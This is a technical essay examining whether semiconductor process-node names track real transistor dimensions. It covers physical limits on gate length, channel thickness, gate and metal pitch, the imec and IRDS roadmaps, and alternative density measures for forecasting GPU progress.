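The model separated gains due to better transistors from gains due to better design. In five benchmarks drawn from three video games, GPU frame rates rose four- to sixfold over six years. Dividing by the improvement expected from the transistors left a factor of 0.95 to 1.44. The paper concluded that transistors had driven most of the progress, but this conclusion is only as reliable as its conversion from process size to transistor performance.

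Sun and colleagues grouped TSMC-made GPUs by process size instead of fitting a formula. Power per transistor fell as process size did, and power per square millimetre stayed between about 1.2 and 1.8 watts on most nodes. At 7 nm, power per square millimetre was above the 98th percentile for all the other nodes. With only eight GPUs at 7 nm, this was weak evidence of a lasting change, but a heat forecast based on the older nodes would have been too low for 7 nm, the next node.

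Newer work shows how uneven the steps between nodes have become. *Defying Moore*, an article about making AI chips on older nodes, gives estimates of relative area that can be compared with the square of process size:

| Step | Area ratio from squared process size | Area ratio in *Defying Moore* |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 12 nm | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 12 to 7 nm | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 7 to 5 nm | 0.51 | 0.55 |
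| 5 to 3 nm | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Scaling area by the square of the ratio of process sizes is nearly right from 7 to 5 nm but badly wrong on either side of that range. *Architecture Carbon Tool v3* (2026), which estimates the emissions of chip designs, scales area by 25/49, the square of 5/7, in one example, and this introduces little error. The same rule would considerably overstate the shrinkage from 5 to 3 nm.

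*Systolic Array-based Architecture for Low-Bit Integerized Vision Transformers* (2025) relies more heavily on the square. It compares chips from different nodes by assuming that throughput rises with the square of the scaling factor. Under that assumption, throughput would rise by a factor of 10.2 between 16 and 5 nm, but the areas in *Defying Moore* imply that density rises by a factor of only 5.3.

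Even correct area factors don't translate directly into speed. *Defying Moore* divides a program's running time into parts limited by calculation, memory bandwidth and latency (waiting for data or for earlier steps), and assumes that a finer node doesn't improve memory bandwidth. In this model, moving from 12 to 3 nm speeds up typical AI workloads by at most 2.9 times, whereas three doublings would suggest an eightfold gain.

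The article tests this model by predicting how much faster Nvidia's A100 is than its predecessor, the V100. For BERT, a language model, the predicted speedup was 2.3 times and the measured speedup was 2.1 times. However, the test used the two chips' actual peak speeds and bandwidths, so it supports the division of running time but not the conversion between nodes.

### What recent studies of GPU trends use

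Most of these methods date from before 2022, and recent studies of GPU progress tend to leave out process size. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted a separate exponential trend to each feature of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs, using only release date as the input. Speed in 16-bit precision doubled every 1.43 years, and memory bandwidth doubled about every 3.4 years. Reproducing both trends from process size would require a separate conversion for each.

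Epoch AI's analysis of AI chips' performance per dollar doesn't use process size either. It measures performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, so switching to numbers with fewer bits doesn't automatically count as progress. It weights each chip by how many were sold. Performance per dollar grew by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent.

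The same data show why process size has become less useful for explaining AI chips. In late 2025, Nvidia's GB200 offered 1.76 times the performance per dollar of the H100, and the GB300 offered 2.33 times, although all three use TSMC processes from the same family. Liang (2025), in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, lists ways to speed up a computer besides a better process, including improved chip design, several chips in one package and faster links between packages.

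A trend fitted directly to time avoids the conversion problem, but it has no term for transistor size, so it can't show what would happen to performance if transistors stopped shrinking. That was the question behind Epoch AI's 2022 forecast.

Chip-design research still uses process size as an input. *From LLM to Silicon* (2026) fits performance, power and area to power laws of the form c × n^k, where *n* is the process size. Each quantity has its own fitted constant and exponent, which absorb the conversion from process size to transistor dimensions, as in the GPU regression.

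### Conditions for safe use

The algebra works only if *c* and *b* are the same for all the chips. They were stable enough for Intel's logic between 130 and 45 nm that even the textbook rule, that area scales with the square of process size, worked. But they weren't stable for SRAM. According to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, TSMC's N3E uses the same SRAM cell as N5, so the cell didn't shrink when the process size fell from 5 to 3 nm. A model fitted to older chips would overestimate how much memory fits on a "3 nm" chip.

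The conversion can also be stable for one part of a chip but not another. *Exstill* (2026) reports estimates by Jouppi and colleagues that, between 45 and 7 nm, the energy needed for arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3, for reading a small block of SRAM by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4, and for driving a given length of wire by a factor of less than 2. A prediction of a chip's total energy use from process size therefore depends on how much of the chip's work is arithmetic.

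Predictions are safest between nodes that the data already cover. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) uses *DeepScaleTool* to convert designs between 65, 45 and 28 nm, well inside the tool's range. The transistor formula from *The Accelerator Wall*, whose data ended at about 12 nm, can overestimate counts at smaller nodes. For a chip of 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of both the A100 and the H100, it gives 58 billion transistors at 7 nm, 7 per cent more than the A100's 54.2 billion. One node later, at 5 nm, it gives 104 billion, 30 per cent more than the H100's 80 billion. Entering 4 nm for the H100 would raise the estimate to 154 billion, almost double the real number.

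Forecasters need to treat manufacturers separately if their process names correspond to different dimensions. A different value of *c* shifts the intercept, which a forecaster can correct for by adding a variable for the manufacturer. A different *b* requires a separate coefficient of process size for each company. Without either correction, a forecaster would treat TSMC's and Samsung's "5 nm" cells as equivalent, even though their densities differ by 30 per cent.

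The simplest solution is to use only one manufacturer's chips. *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026) fits a power curve to GPUs made on TSMC's 4 nm process and leaves out two that Samsung made at 8 nm, because the older process uses more power per transistor. The Samsung GPUs differ in generation as well as manufacturer, so leaving them out would make sense even if the two companies named their nodes the same way.

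Finally, a successful regression provides no basis for comparing process size with an absolute length. Predicting the speed of Nvidia's L40 from its "5 nm" process requires no such comparison, but checking when process size reaches the 0.7 nm width of a laboratory fin does. Suppose that a dimension has a floor *F*. It reaches the floor when:

process size = (F / c)^(1/b)

The regression estimates only A − G × log10(c) and G × b, which are not enough to determine *c* or *b*. If *b* is 1, for example, *c* could be 1 or 5 and the predicted speed of every GPU would be the same. But the dimension would reach a floor of 5 nm at a process size of 5 nm if *c* is 1, and at a process size of 1 nm if *c* is 5. Those process sizes are eleven years apart on Epoch AI's trend.

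## Which dimensions reach a limit, and when

The gate, the channel, the insulator under the gate, and the spacing of gates and wires each stop shrinking at a different length and for a different reason. The insulator reached its limit in the 2000s, but chips kept getting denser for two decades afterwards.

### The gate insulator

The gate's electric field has to pass through the insulator to reach the channel, so a thinner insulator gives the gate more control. For decades manufacturers used silicon dioxide and made it thinner with each generation. Quantum tunnelling put an end to this. An electron has a small chance of passing through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb over, and the chance rises steeply as the barrier gets thinner. For a simple rectangular barrier:

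probability ≈ e^(−2κd)

κ ≈ 5.1 × √(barrier height × effective mass)

Here *d* is the insulator's thickness in nanometres and the barrier height is in electronvolts. The effective mass is the mass the electron appears to have inside the material, as a fraction of its ordinary mass. With typical values for silicon dioxide, a barrier height of 3.1 and an effective mass of 0.4, κ is about 5.7 per nanometre. Removing 0.2 nm of insulator, roughly the width of an atom, then lets about ten times as much current leak through.

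Epoch AI's table of limits cites a 2000 paper that put the practical minimum thickness of the insulating layer at 1.3 nm. An ideal layer needs about 0.7 nm to work as a barrier, and surface roughness adds at least another 0.6 nm. Chipmakers reached this limit at around the time they turned to multicore processors, according to *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*.

They got around it by switching to hafnium oxide and other "high-k" insulators, which work in thicker layers. Engineers describe such a layer by its equivalent oxide thickness, the thickness of silicon dioxide that would have the same effect:

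equivalent thickness = real thickness × 3.9 / k

Silicon dioxide has a dielectric constant *k* of 3.9. A 3 nm layer with a *k* of 20 has the same capacitance per unit area as 0.6 nm of silicon dioxide, but silicon dioxide that thin would be far too leaky to use.

High-k materials also have limits. In 2015 ITRS, the predecessor of IRDS, warned that materials with a *k* above 30 bring diminishing returns. A thin film of silicon dioxide also remains between the high-k layer and the silicon, and removing it creates defects that slow the current and make the transistor less reliable. The gate designs in imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, from September 2026, still include that film.

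### Channel thickness

The fins and sheets in recent transistors are about 6 to 7 nm thick. Engineers would like them thinner because the gate controls a thin channel better, but very thin silicon has two problems.

Two effects limit how thin a transistor's channel can be. The first is surface scattering. In a thin channel, more of the moving charge collides with the surfaces and slows down. The second is quantum confinement. Squeezing electrons into a thin layer raises their energy, which changes the voltage at which the transistor switches on. This energy grows with the inverse square of the thickness, so a thickness error of one atomic layer shifts it about 27 times as much in a 2 nm channel as in a 6 nm one. Such errors make transistors on the same chip switch on at slightly different voltages, which makes the chip hard to run at low power.

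The 2015 roadmap nonetheless projected channels thinner than 2 nm for 2023 to 2030, while noting that neither effect was well understood at that thickness. Later experiments suggest this was too optimistic. Lammers reports that Intel thinned the sheets in a research transistor to 3 nm without slowing the electrons, but that surface scattering made thinner sheets perform worse. So 3 nm is a reasonable estimate of the minimum channel thickness for silicon, although it comes from one company's research device.

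Other materials can form thinner channels. Molybdenum disulfide (MoS2) forms natural layers three atoms thick, about 0.6 nm, with no rough surfaces to scatter the charge. Intel (2023) announced transistors with channels made from this family of materials, including a p-type one on a 300 mm wafer, the size that factories use. But imec's latest roadmap includes such channels only at its final node, in 2041.

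### Gate length

When the gate is too short, the drain's electric field reaches into the channel and lowers the barrier that should block the current. In a common approximation, the shortest usable gate length is proportional to the square root of the product of the channel thickness and the equivalent oxide thickness. The limits on those two dimensions therefore also limit gate length. If the insulator stays the same, halving the gate length requires a channel a quarter as thick. A 6.5 nm sheet would have to be thinned to 1.6 nm, well below the thickness at which Intel saw scattering.

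The 2016 and 2020 editions of IRDS both projected that gate length would stop shrinking at around 12 nm because of this loss of control. A FinFET's 16 nm gate is only a third longer than that.

Electrons can also tunnel straight from source to drain. The barrier there is much lower than the one in the insulator, so it has to be much thicker to block them. With a height of 0.4 electronvolts and an effective mass of 0.2, the formula gives a tunnelling probability of about 3 in 100 million for a 6 nm gate and 2 in 10,000 for a 3 nm gate. An "off" transistor should carry at least tens of thousands of times less current than an "on" one, so tunnelling is negligible at 6 nm and a serious problem at 3 nm. This estimate is rough because real barriers aren't rectangular, but it agrees with a 2010 paper in Epoch AI's table that put the minimum gate length at around 3 nm.

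Intel has made silicon transistors with 6 nm gates, half the length that IRDS treats as the minimum. Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* reports "excellent transistor performance" at that length and describes this as significant headroom for future chips. The researchers had to optimise the source, the drain and their doping (the impurities that set how silicon conducts) for 6 nm gates, and sheet thickness played a major role.

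The 12 nm limit is best read as a judgement about what is worth manufacturing, and it could be too high. The 3 nm limit is firmer because it comes from tunnelling, though nobody would design a product close to it.

### Gate pitch

Shortening the gate saves little space because the contact and spacers take up most of the gate pitch. The 2020 edition of the IRDS projected that gate pitch would stop shrinking at 38 nm, with the gate taking up 12 nm and the contact about 14 nm, which leaves about 12 nm for the two spacers. Using Intel's 6 nm gate would halve the gate length but reduce the pitch only to 32 nm, or by 16 per cent.

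The contact is hard to shrink because a smaller one has more electrical resistance. In 2015 the roadmap estimated that resistance between the contact and the channel already reduced a transistor's current by a third. By 2020 the estimate was 40 per cent or more. Thinner spacers bring the gate closer to the contact, which raises the capacitance between them, and the transistor has to charge that capacitance each time it switches.

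IRDS chose a minimum gate pitch of 38 nm as a compromise that leaves enough room for an acceptable contact, though no single effect rules out a smaller pitch. The lowest gate pitch on imec's current roadmap is 39 nm, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because the IRDS team included an imec researcher.

### Metal pitch

The tightest wires face one limit in printing and another in carrying current. Chipmakers print them with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the finest half-pitch they can print in one exposure is:

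half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ depends on the rest of the printing process. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Always Be Curious gives a resolution of 13 nm for today's machines, which have an aperture of 0.33, and 8 nm for the newer "High-NA" machines, which have an aperture of 0.55. Both resolutions imply a k₁ of about 0.32, and they correspond to metal pitches of 26 and 16 nm. A proposed "hyper-NA" machine with an aperture of 0.75 would reach a pitch of about 12 nm at the same k₁.

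Factories can't quite achieve those figures. In *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, Samavedam puts the practical limit for today's machines at a pitch of 28 to 32 nm. But manufacturers can print finer wires by splitting a pattern over two exposures, which is presumably how TSMC reached 23 nm with N3E.

The difficulty of printing small features therefore raises their cost more than it limits their size. Semiconductor Engineering's *Manufacturing Bits* reports that, according to the IRDS lithography roadmap, existing EUV machines could resolve even the roadmap's smallest lines with double patterning. But printing billions of lines reliably is harder than resolving one in principle. IRDS's *Lithography* (2020) listed no known manufacturing solution for the tightest logic wires it expected in 2028, 2031 and 2034.

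Chipmakers disagree about when High-NA lithography machines will be worth buying. imec and Intel expect to use them at the A14 generation. TSMC plans to start producing its own A14 in 2028 but has no plans to use High-NA at any node through 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

Wire resistance may be harder to avoid. Copper wires need a lining that stops the copper from spreading into the insulator, and the lining doesn't get thinner in proportion to the wire. If the lining takes up 2 nm on each side, narrowing a wire by a third, from 12 nm to 8 nm, halves the width of the copper, from 8 nm to 4 nm. Electrons in a narrow wire also scatter more often from its surfaces and the boundaries between copper crystals, which raises resistance further.

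In 2020 IRDS wrote that wire resistance had started to increase exponentially. Mainly for this reason, it expected processor clock speeds to rise from 3.1 GHz in 2020 to 3.5 GHz in 2025 and then fall to 2.9 GHz by 2034. Neighbouring wires also cannot be placed too close together, because the insulator between them would break down over time.

New metals could lower this limit. In *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034*, Mujtaba describes another imec roadmap on which ruthenium replaces copper at around the "1 nm" node, with air gaps between the wires. Conductors such as platinum cobalt oxide would follow at pitches of 12 to 16 nm. The metal pitch estimate is the least certain of the five because it depends on materials that chipmakers have not yet used for these wires in production.

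### How much room is left

The table compares these floors with recent values, in nanometres. The last column divides one by the other.

| Quantity | Recent value | Expected floor | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon channel thickness | 6.5 | about 3 | 2.2 |
| Gate length | about 16 | about 12 | 1.3 |
| Gate pitch | 48 | 38–39 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Metal pitch | 23 | 12–16 | 1.4–1.9 |
| Process size, with Epoch AI's 0.7 nm | 3 | 0.7 | 4.3 |

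Every physical dimension in the table is much larger than 0.7 nm, but each has proportionally less room to shrink than process size appears to have. A forecaster who replaces process size with gate length also has to replace the 0.7 nm limit, because comparing a 16 nm gate with that limit would wrongly suggest that gates can still shrink by a factor of 23.

### Laboratory devices and factories

A working transistor in a laboratory shows that its dimensions are physically possible. A factory has to make billions of nearly identical transistors, and designs often fail at that stage.

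imec's forksheet is a recent example. It is a nanosheet design with an insulating wall that lets transistors sit closer together. imec demonstrated working forksheets in 2021, with a wall between the n-type and p-type transistors. To reach the intended cell height, the wall had to be only 8 to 10 nm thick, and the later etching steps could make it thinner still. imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* explains that concerns like this led the centre to move the wall to the edge of the cell, where it can be about 15 nm thick.

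CFETs are at an earlier stage. In 2026 imec reported that 85 per cent of the p-type transistors in the lower layer of its CFETs worked, up from 45 per cent. That is a large improvement for a research line, but if failures were independent, only about 20 per cent of circuits with ten such transistors would work.

Laboratory devices may also be advanced in one dimension and ordinary in the others. Semiconductor Digest lists TSMC's first CFET inverter, a basic logic circuit, with a gate pitch of 48 nm. Stacking the transistors was new, but the gate pitch was the same as in N3E, which TSMC was already selling.

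### The origin of the 0.7 nm limit

Epoch AI's 0.7 nm limit comes from a laboratory FinFET that is extreme in one dimension, the width of its fin. Researchers made the fin in 2020 by growing a single upright layer of MoS2. Epoch AI chose 0.7 nm because it took the fin to be that wide and expected that going below that width would be impossible or at least very difficult.

The 0.7 nm figure describes the thickness of the MoS2 channel, not a gate length or a pitch. It isn't a limit for silicon, which no GPU maker has replaced with MoS2. The figure is also slightly puzzling, since Epoch AI's table gives the thickness of the MoS2 layer as about 0.6 nm. The same row also lists a paper on ultrathin gate oxides, and another row gives 0.7 nm as the minimum thickness of an ideal oxide barrier, so the two numbers may have been mixed up.

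Epoch AI also justified the limit by saying that 0.7 nm is only slightly more than the diameter of a silicon atom, which it gave as 0.43 nm. In its table, 0.43 nm is the diameter of a molecule of five silicon atoms. A single silicon atom is about half as wide.

The other limits in the table refer to several different dimensions:

| Limit | Dimension according to Epoch AI | What the argument is about |
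|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 nm | Gate length of any silicon transistor | The spacing of silicon's crystal lattice, because a component needs at least one atom |
| 0.7 nm | Fin width | A one-layer MoS2 fin |
| Less than 1 nm | Fin width | A one-layer MoS2 fin, apparently the same one |
| 1.3 nm | "Gate width" | Thickness of the silicon dioxide under the gate |
| 3 nm | Channel or gate length | Minimum gate length in silicon |

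Epoch AI summarised this literature as a range from 0.7 to 3 nm. The lower end is a channel thickness and the upper end is a gate length, so the range doesn't express uncertainty about any one dimension. A transistor could reach both limits at once, with a channel 0.7 nm thick under a gate 3 nm long. Chipmakers had already met the limit in the 1.3 nm entry, and got around it, more than a decade before the forecast.

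Epoch AI gave little weight to proof-of-concept results such as the prototype, and placed most of its simulated limits well above 0.7 nm. It also recognised that heat and interference might stop designers from packing atom-sized transistors closely together. But these higher limits still do not refer to a particular transistor dimension, and the model compares them with process size, which does not measure one either.

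The choice of dimension matters most in the last step of the forecast, which converts the size limit into a number of cores. The number of transistors that fit on a chip depends on gate pitch and cell height. A thinner fin can increase that number only indirectly, by allowing a shorter gate.

### How the roadmaps have changed

The roadmaps specify which dimension each limit applies to, but their dates have been unreliable. The 2015 edition was the most optimistic and projected gates shorter than 10 nm for 2023 to 2030. ITRS's *Lithography* (2015) also contains what appears to be a series of metal half-pitches for processors, falling from 26 nm in 2015 to 12 nm in 2019 and 6 nm in 2024. The 2015 value matches Intel's 14 nm process, which had a metal pitch of 52 nm. By 2024 the half-pitch of TSMC's N3E was 11.5 nm, almost twice the forecast.

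A year later, IRDS raised the minimum gate length to 12 nm and kept it there in 2020. The other limits changed considerably between those two editions:

| | 2016 edition | 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Pitches stop shrinking | around 2024 | around 2028 |
| No room for further shrinking in a flat layout | after 2024 | after 2031 |
| Gate length | about 12 nm | about 12 nm |
| Contact width | about 11 nm | about 14 nm |
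| Left for two spacers | about 1 nm | about 12 nm |
| Gate pitch | 24 nm | 38 nm |

The values in the spacer row are calculated by subtraction. The 2016 numbers leave only about half a nanometre for each spacer, so they can't describe an ordinary transistor. IRDS probably assumed vertical transistors, in which the current flows up through the chip. The gate length then depends on the thickness of a layer and takes up no room in the pitch. Chipmakers instead chose nanosheets, whose gates still lie flat, and the expected minimum pitch rose by more than half.

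Over four years, the forecast saturation date moved four years later, even though the new floor was much closer to the pitches then in use. The date moved because pitches were shrinking more slowly than IRDS had projected, not because the limit had become easier to overcome.

Epoch AI cited the 2022 IRDS edition, which still gave 2028, as a prediction similar to its own. The dates are similar, but the IRDS date is for the minimum pitches and Epoch AI's is for a process size of around 1.5 nm, so their agreement gives little support to either date.

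IRDS expects manufacturers to stack transistors after the pitches stop shrinking. Each extra layer adds steps in which something can go wrong. IRDS's *Lithography* (2023) estimates that defects in each EUV layer would have to fall by roughly a factor of ten per node, many times faster than they are falling now.

### imec's roadmap to 2041

In May 2026 imec published a roadmap that extends to 2041. Its nodes are named in ångströms, so A14 means 1.4 nm and A2 means 0.2 nm. The dimensions come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, and the date for A2 comes from Always Be Curious. The metal pitch in the table is the cell height divided by the number of wiring tracks. All sizes are in nanometres.

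| Node | Process size | Year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Tracks | Implied metal pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 6 | 22 |
| A14 | 1.4 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5.5 | 21 |
| A10 | 1 | 2030–2031 | 42 | 98 | 5.5 | 18 |
| A7 | 0.7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 4.5 | 18 |
| A5 | 0.5 | 2035–2036 | 42 | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| A3 | 0.3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3 | 17 |
| A2 | 0.2 | 2041 | — | — | — | — |

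The implied pitches are approximate. Always Be Curious gives a range of 12 to 16 nm for A3. A forum post by benb (2025), in *IMEC Roadmap to 2A on TechTechPotato*, lists 22, 21 and 18 nm for the first three nodes on the previous year's roadmap, which match the calculated values.

On this roadmap, the process size halves about every 4.5 years, close to the 4.76 years in Epoch AI's trend. Gate pitch falls by only 19 per cent between 2026 and 2038, and doesn't fall at all from A10 to A5. Most of the reduction in area comes from cell height, which CFETs help lower.

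A7 has a process size of 0.7 nm, exactly Epoch AI's limit. imec expects this node in 2033, with gates 42 nm apart, and plans three more after it. The last has a process size of 0.2 nm, slightly less than the width of one silicon atom. The smallest pitch imec gives for A3 is still more than 50 times the width of an atom.

The shorter cells are not guaranteed either, because the sheets inside them are narrower and carry less current. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* finds in simulations that each node needs further changes to keep its speed. A7 needs less capacitance around the gate, A5 needs a forksheet wall, and A3 also needs silicon with different crystal orientations for the n-type and p-type transistors. Even the column for the current node, N2, lists targets. Intel's 18A, in the same class, has a gate pitch of 50 nm and cells at least 160 nm high.

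imec's dates have slipped as well. In February 2023, imec's *Smaller, better, faster* predicted a 0.2 nm node by 2036, five years earlier than the current roadmap. eeNews Europe's *imec charts path beyond 1nm* gave 2028 for A10, which is now due in 2030 or 2031. The other research roadmap that Mujtaba describes is later still, with A2 in 2043, although its dates mark the end of development and not the start of production.

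The dimensions attached to each name have changed too. On an older imec roadmap reported by SemiWiki, the "3 nm" node had a gate pitch of 44 to 48 nm and a metal pitch of 21 to 24 nm, while the "2 nm" node had a gate pitch of 40 to 44 nm and a metal pitch of 18 to 21 nm. On the 2026 roadmap, N2 has a gate pitch of 48 nm and a metal pitch of 22 nm, which would have made it a "3 nm" node on the older one. Samavedam's version had a gate pitch of 36 to 40 nm from A7 onwards, but imec now expects 42 nm at both A7 and A5. Between June 2025 and May 2026, the planned cell height for A10 rose from 90 to 98 nm.

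imec's expected date for CFETs has slipped by about a year, compared with three years for the A7 node. In 2022, Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* reported that imec expected CFETs in about 2032, after A7. imec now considers them a candidate for A7 itself, in 2033.

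## Density and pitch as replacements for process size

On imec's roadmap, process size falls to 0.3 nm by 2038, while neighbouring gates are still 39 nm apart. Forecasters can get a more realistic trend from the spacing of features on the chip or the number of transistors per square millimetre. Engineers have proposed several measures of each kind, and all of them imply much slower progress than process size does.

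### Measures based on pitch

In April 2020, Gargini proposed replacing the node name with three numbers: the gate pitch (G), the metal pitch (M) and the number of transistor layers, or tiers (T). Moore gives G48M36T1 as the label for the roadmap's "5 nm" node. Multiplying the two pitches gives 1,728 square nanometres, a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor can take up. Dividing by T extends the estimate to stacked transistors.

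A forecast based on this label needs a separate trend and floor for each pitch, plus an assumption about tiers. On imec's roadmap, the product of the pitches falls from 1,056 square nanometres for N2 in 2026 to about 650 for A3 in 2038, so density rises 1.6-fold. If A3's CFETs count as two tiers, density rises about 3.2-fold. Squaring the ratio of the process sizes would give a 44-fold rise.

Multiplying gate pitch by cell height, which gives the area of a unit cell, also shows density rising about 3.2-fold. The two methods agree because cutting the number of wiring tracks from six to three reduces area as much as adding a second tier. A CFET's cell height already includes the saving from stacking, so dividing by the number of tiers as well would count that saving twice.

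For existing chips, cell height is the better choice because it captures savings that the pitches miss. Compare TSMC's N3E with Intel's 18A:

| Measure | N3E | Intel 18A | Density of 18A relative to N3E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process size squared | 3² | 1.8² | 2.8 |
| Gate pitch × metal pitch | 48 × 23 | 50 × 32 | 0.69 |
| Gate pitch × cell height | 48 × 143 | 50 × 160 | 0.86 |

Process size implies that 18A is almost three times as dense as N3E, but transistor density and metal pitch both show that it is less dense. Metal pitch exaggerates how much less dense it is because Intel fits its cells into fewer tracks.

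### Measures that count transistors

In 2017 Mark Bohr, then a senior fellow at Intel, proposed averaging the densities of two common circuits. One is a NAND gate, a simple logic circuit with two inputs and four transistors. The other is a scan flip-flop, a larger circuit that stores one bit and includes extra parts for testing. Bohr weighted them by their shares in a typical design:

density = 0.6 × (4 / NAND area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors / flip-flop area)

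Suppose that on N3E the NAND gate is three gate pitches wide and the flip-flop has 32 transistors and is 20 gate pitches wide. With a gate pitch of 48 nm and a cell height of 143 nm, the two circuits have densities of 194 and 233 million transistors per square millimetre. The weighted average is 210 million.

Both areas are multiples of gate pitch times cell height. Bohr's formula therefore gives the same trend as the unit cell unless designers fit the same circuit into fewer gate pitches. The formula's advantage is that it gives a transistor count, which a forecaster can convert into a number of cores.

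The unit cell also limits density, since it holds at most one n-type and one p-type transistor. For N3E, the limit is 291 million transistors per square millimetre. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* reports TechInsights estimates of about 313 million for TSMC's N2, 238 million for Intel 18A and 231 million for Samsung's SF2. That makes N2 about 32 per cent denser than 18A, although the names imply that 18A is the densest of the three. Jones notes that TechInsights had to estimate Intel's pitches itself. The dimensions Intel has since published allow at most 250 million, so the estimate for 18A is plausible.

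Philip Wong of Stanford University and other chip researchers wanted a measure of the whole computer, so they proposed three densities, each per square millimetre: logic transistors, cells of main memory, and connections between logic and memory. If the chip has several tiers, the counts include every tier above that square millimetre. Moore reports that a system combining the best published values would have had 260 million transistors, 200 million memory cells and 12,000 connections per square millimetre.

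The group chose numbers that rise with progress and have no natural endpoint because they worried that node names shrinking towards zero were putting students off the field.

A forecast based on these densities could show that memory or connections were limiting a chip even as its logic improved. But connection density rises in jumps when manufacturers introduce new packaging, so a log-linear trend fits it poorly. Wong's group also found that the three densities had grown in balance for decades. That is weak evidence that they will continue to, because any quantities that rise steadily will correlate.

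### The density of a finished GPU

The simplest measure is the number of transistors on a chip divided by its area. Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, has 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon. Each is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, which is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres. So:

density ≥ 208,000 million / (2 × 858) = 121 million per square millimetre

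The same division gives 66 million transistors per square millimetre for the A100 (54.2 billion on 826 square millimetres) and 98 million for the H100 (80 billion on 814), a 1.5-fold rise in density. Squaring the ratio of their process sizes would give a 2.0-fold rise if the H100 counts as 5 nm, and a 3.1-fold rise if it counts as 4 nm.

Chip density also depends heavily on what the chip is for. Nvidia made the L40 on the same process as the H100 and released it in the same year, but the L40 has 125 million transistors per square millimetre, 28 per cent more than the H100. A forecaster who put the L40 after the H100 in a short series would mistake this difference for progress in manufacturing.

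### Memory, logic and the mixed figure

On-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking, which can be seen from density but not from process size. Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC* reports that the SRAM cell, which stores one bit in six transistors, shrank by 5 per cent from N5 to the first version of N3, and not at all from N5 to N3E. Logic became 1.6 to 1.7 times as dense over the same step. If the SRAM cell's area had scaled with the square of the process size, it would have shrunk by 64 per cent.

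In 2026, MediaTek, a designer of phone processors, presented data that confirm the stall. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026) reports that a larger and faster type of SRAM cell grew by 1 to 2 per cent from N5 to N3E, and was only 2 per cent smaller at N2 than at N5. A type with eight transistors shrank more, by 18 per cent between N5 and N2.

Published figures for the smallest SRAM cell on N2 differ. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives about 0.0175 square micrometres, down from 0.021 on N3E. But Lapedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, and IEEE Spectrum (2025) both give 0.021 for N2 after TSMC's later conference presentation, which would mean the cell has not shrunk since N5.

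The larger figure is more likely to be right. A block of SRAM also contains circuits for reading and writing the cells, and Lapedus reports that TSMC made these circuits smaller. N3E stores 31.8 megabits per square millimetre, so cells of 0.021 square micrometres fill 67 per cent of the block. N2 stores 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, so cells of the same size would fill 80 per cent. If the cells still filled 67 per cent, each would measure almost exactly 0.0175 square micrometres, which is the smaller figure.

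This also helps to explain TSMC's claim that N2 is at least 1.15 times as dense as N3E for its mix of 50 per cent logic, 30 per cent SRAM and 20 per cent analogue circuits. Tom's Hardware reports a gain of up to 20 per cent for logic alone, and SRAM blocks also gained about 20 per cent. If the analogue circuits didn't shrink at all, the new area would be:

0.5 / 1.2 + 0.3 / 1.2 + 0.2 = 0.87

This corresponds to a density gain of 1.15, so the announced figures are consistent with one another.

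MediaTek's data show a smaller gain in logic density than TSMC announced. Logic area falls by 40 per cent from N5 to N2, which makes logic 1.67 times as dense. The announced gains of 1.6 at N3E and then 1.2 at N2 would make it 1.92 times as dense. Either the gains were smaller than announced, or MediaTek compared different cells from those in TSMC's figures.

Tom's Hardware lists TSMC's A14, due in 2028, as 1.23 times as dense as N2 for logic and 1.2 times as dense for the mixed chip. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026) reports that SRAM cells will shrink by almost 20 per cent, after hardly changing since 2020. The next node, A13, saves another 6 per cent of area, according to TSMC (2026).

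The choice of measure makes an enormous difference to the trend from N5 in 2020 to A14 in 2028:

| Measure | Density gain, N5 to A14 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Process size squared | 12.8 | 2.2 years |
| Logic, as announced | 2.4 | 6.5 years |
| Mixed chip, as announced | 1.8 | 9.5 years |
| SRAM cell | 1.25 | 25 years |

The mixed row uses TSMC's figure of 1.3 for the step from N5 to N3E. With MediaTek's figure for logic up to N2, the doubling time for logic would be 7.7 years.

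### Objections to the replacements

Cline, an engineer at the processor designer Arm, told Moore that no single logic density suits every kind of chip. CPUs, GPUs and other processors contain different proportions of logic and SRAM. Arm gave up on a single figure and now measures blocks taken from complete processor designs.

A forecaster can answer this by extrapolating logic and SRAM separately, then combining them in the chip's proportions. TSMC's mix seems reasonable for a typical processor. SemiWiki reports measurements of ten chips from the 7 and 5 nm generations, in which logic took up just under half the area and memory just under a third.

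Finished chips also fall short of the density their process allows. SemiAnalysis calculates in *Apple's A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* that Apple's A14 phone chip reached 78 per cent of the theoretical density of TSMC's 5 nm process, compared with more than 90 per cent for earlier Apple chips. TSMC advertised a 1.8-fold density gain for the 5 nm process, but Apple achieved a 1.49-fold gain.

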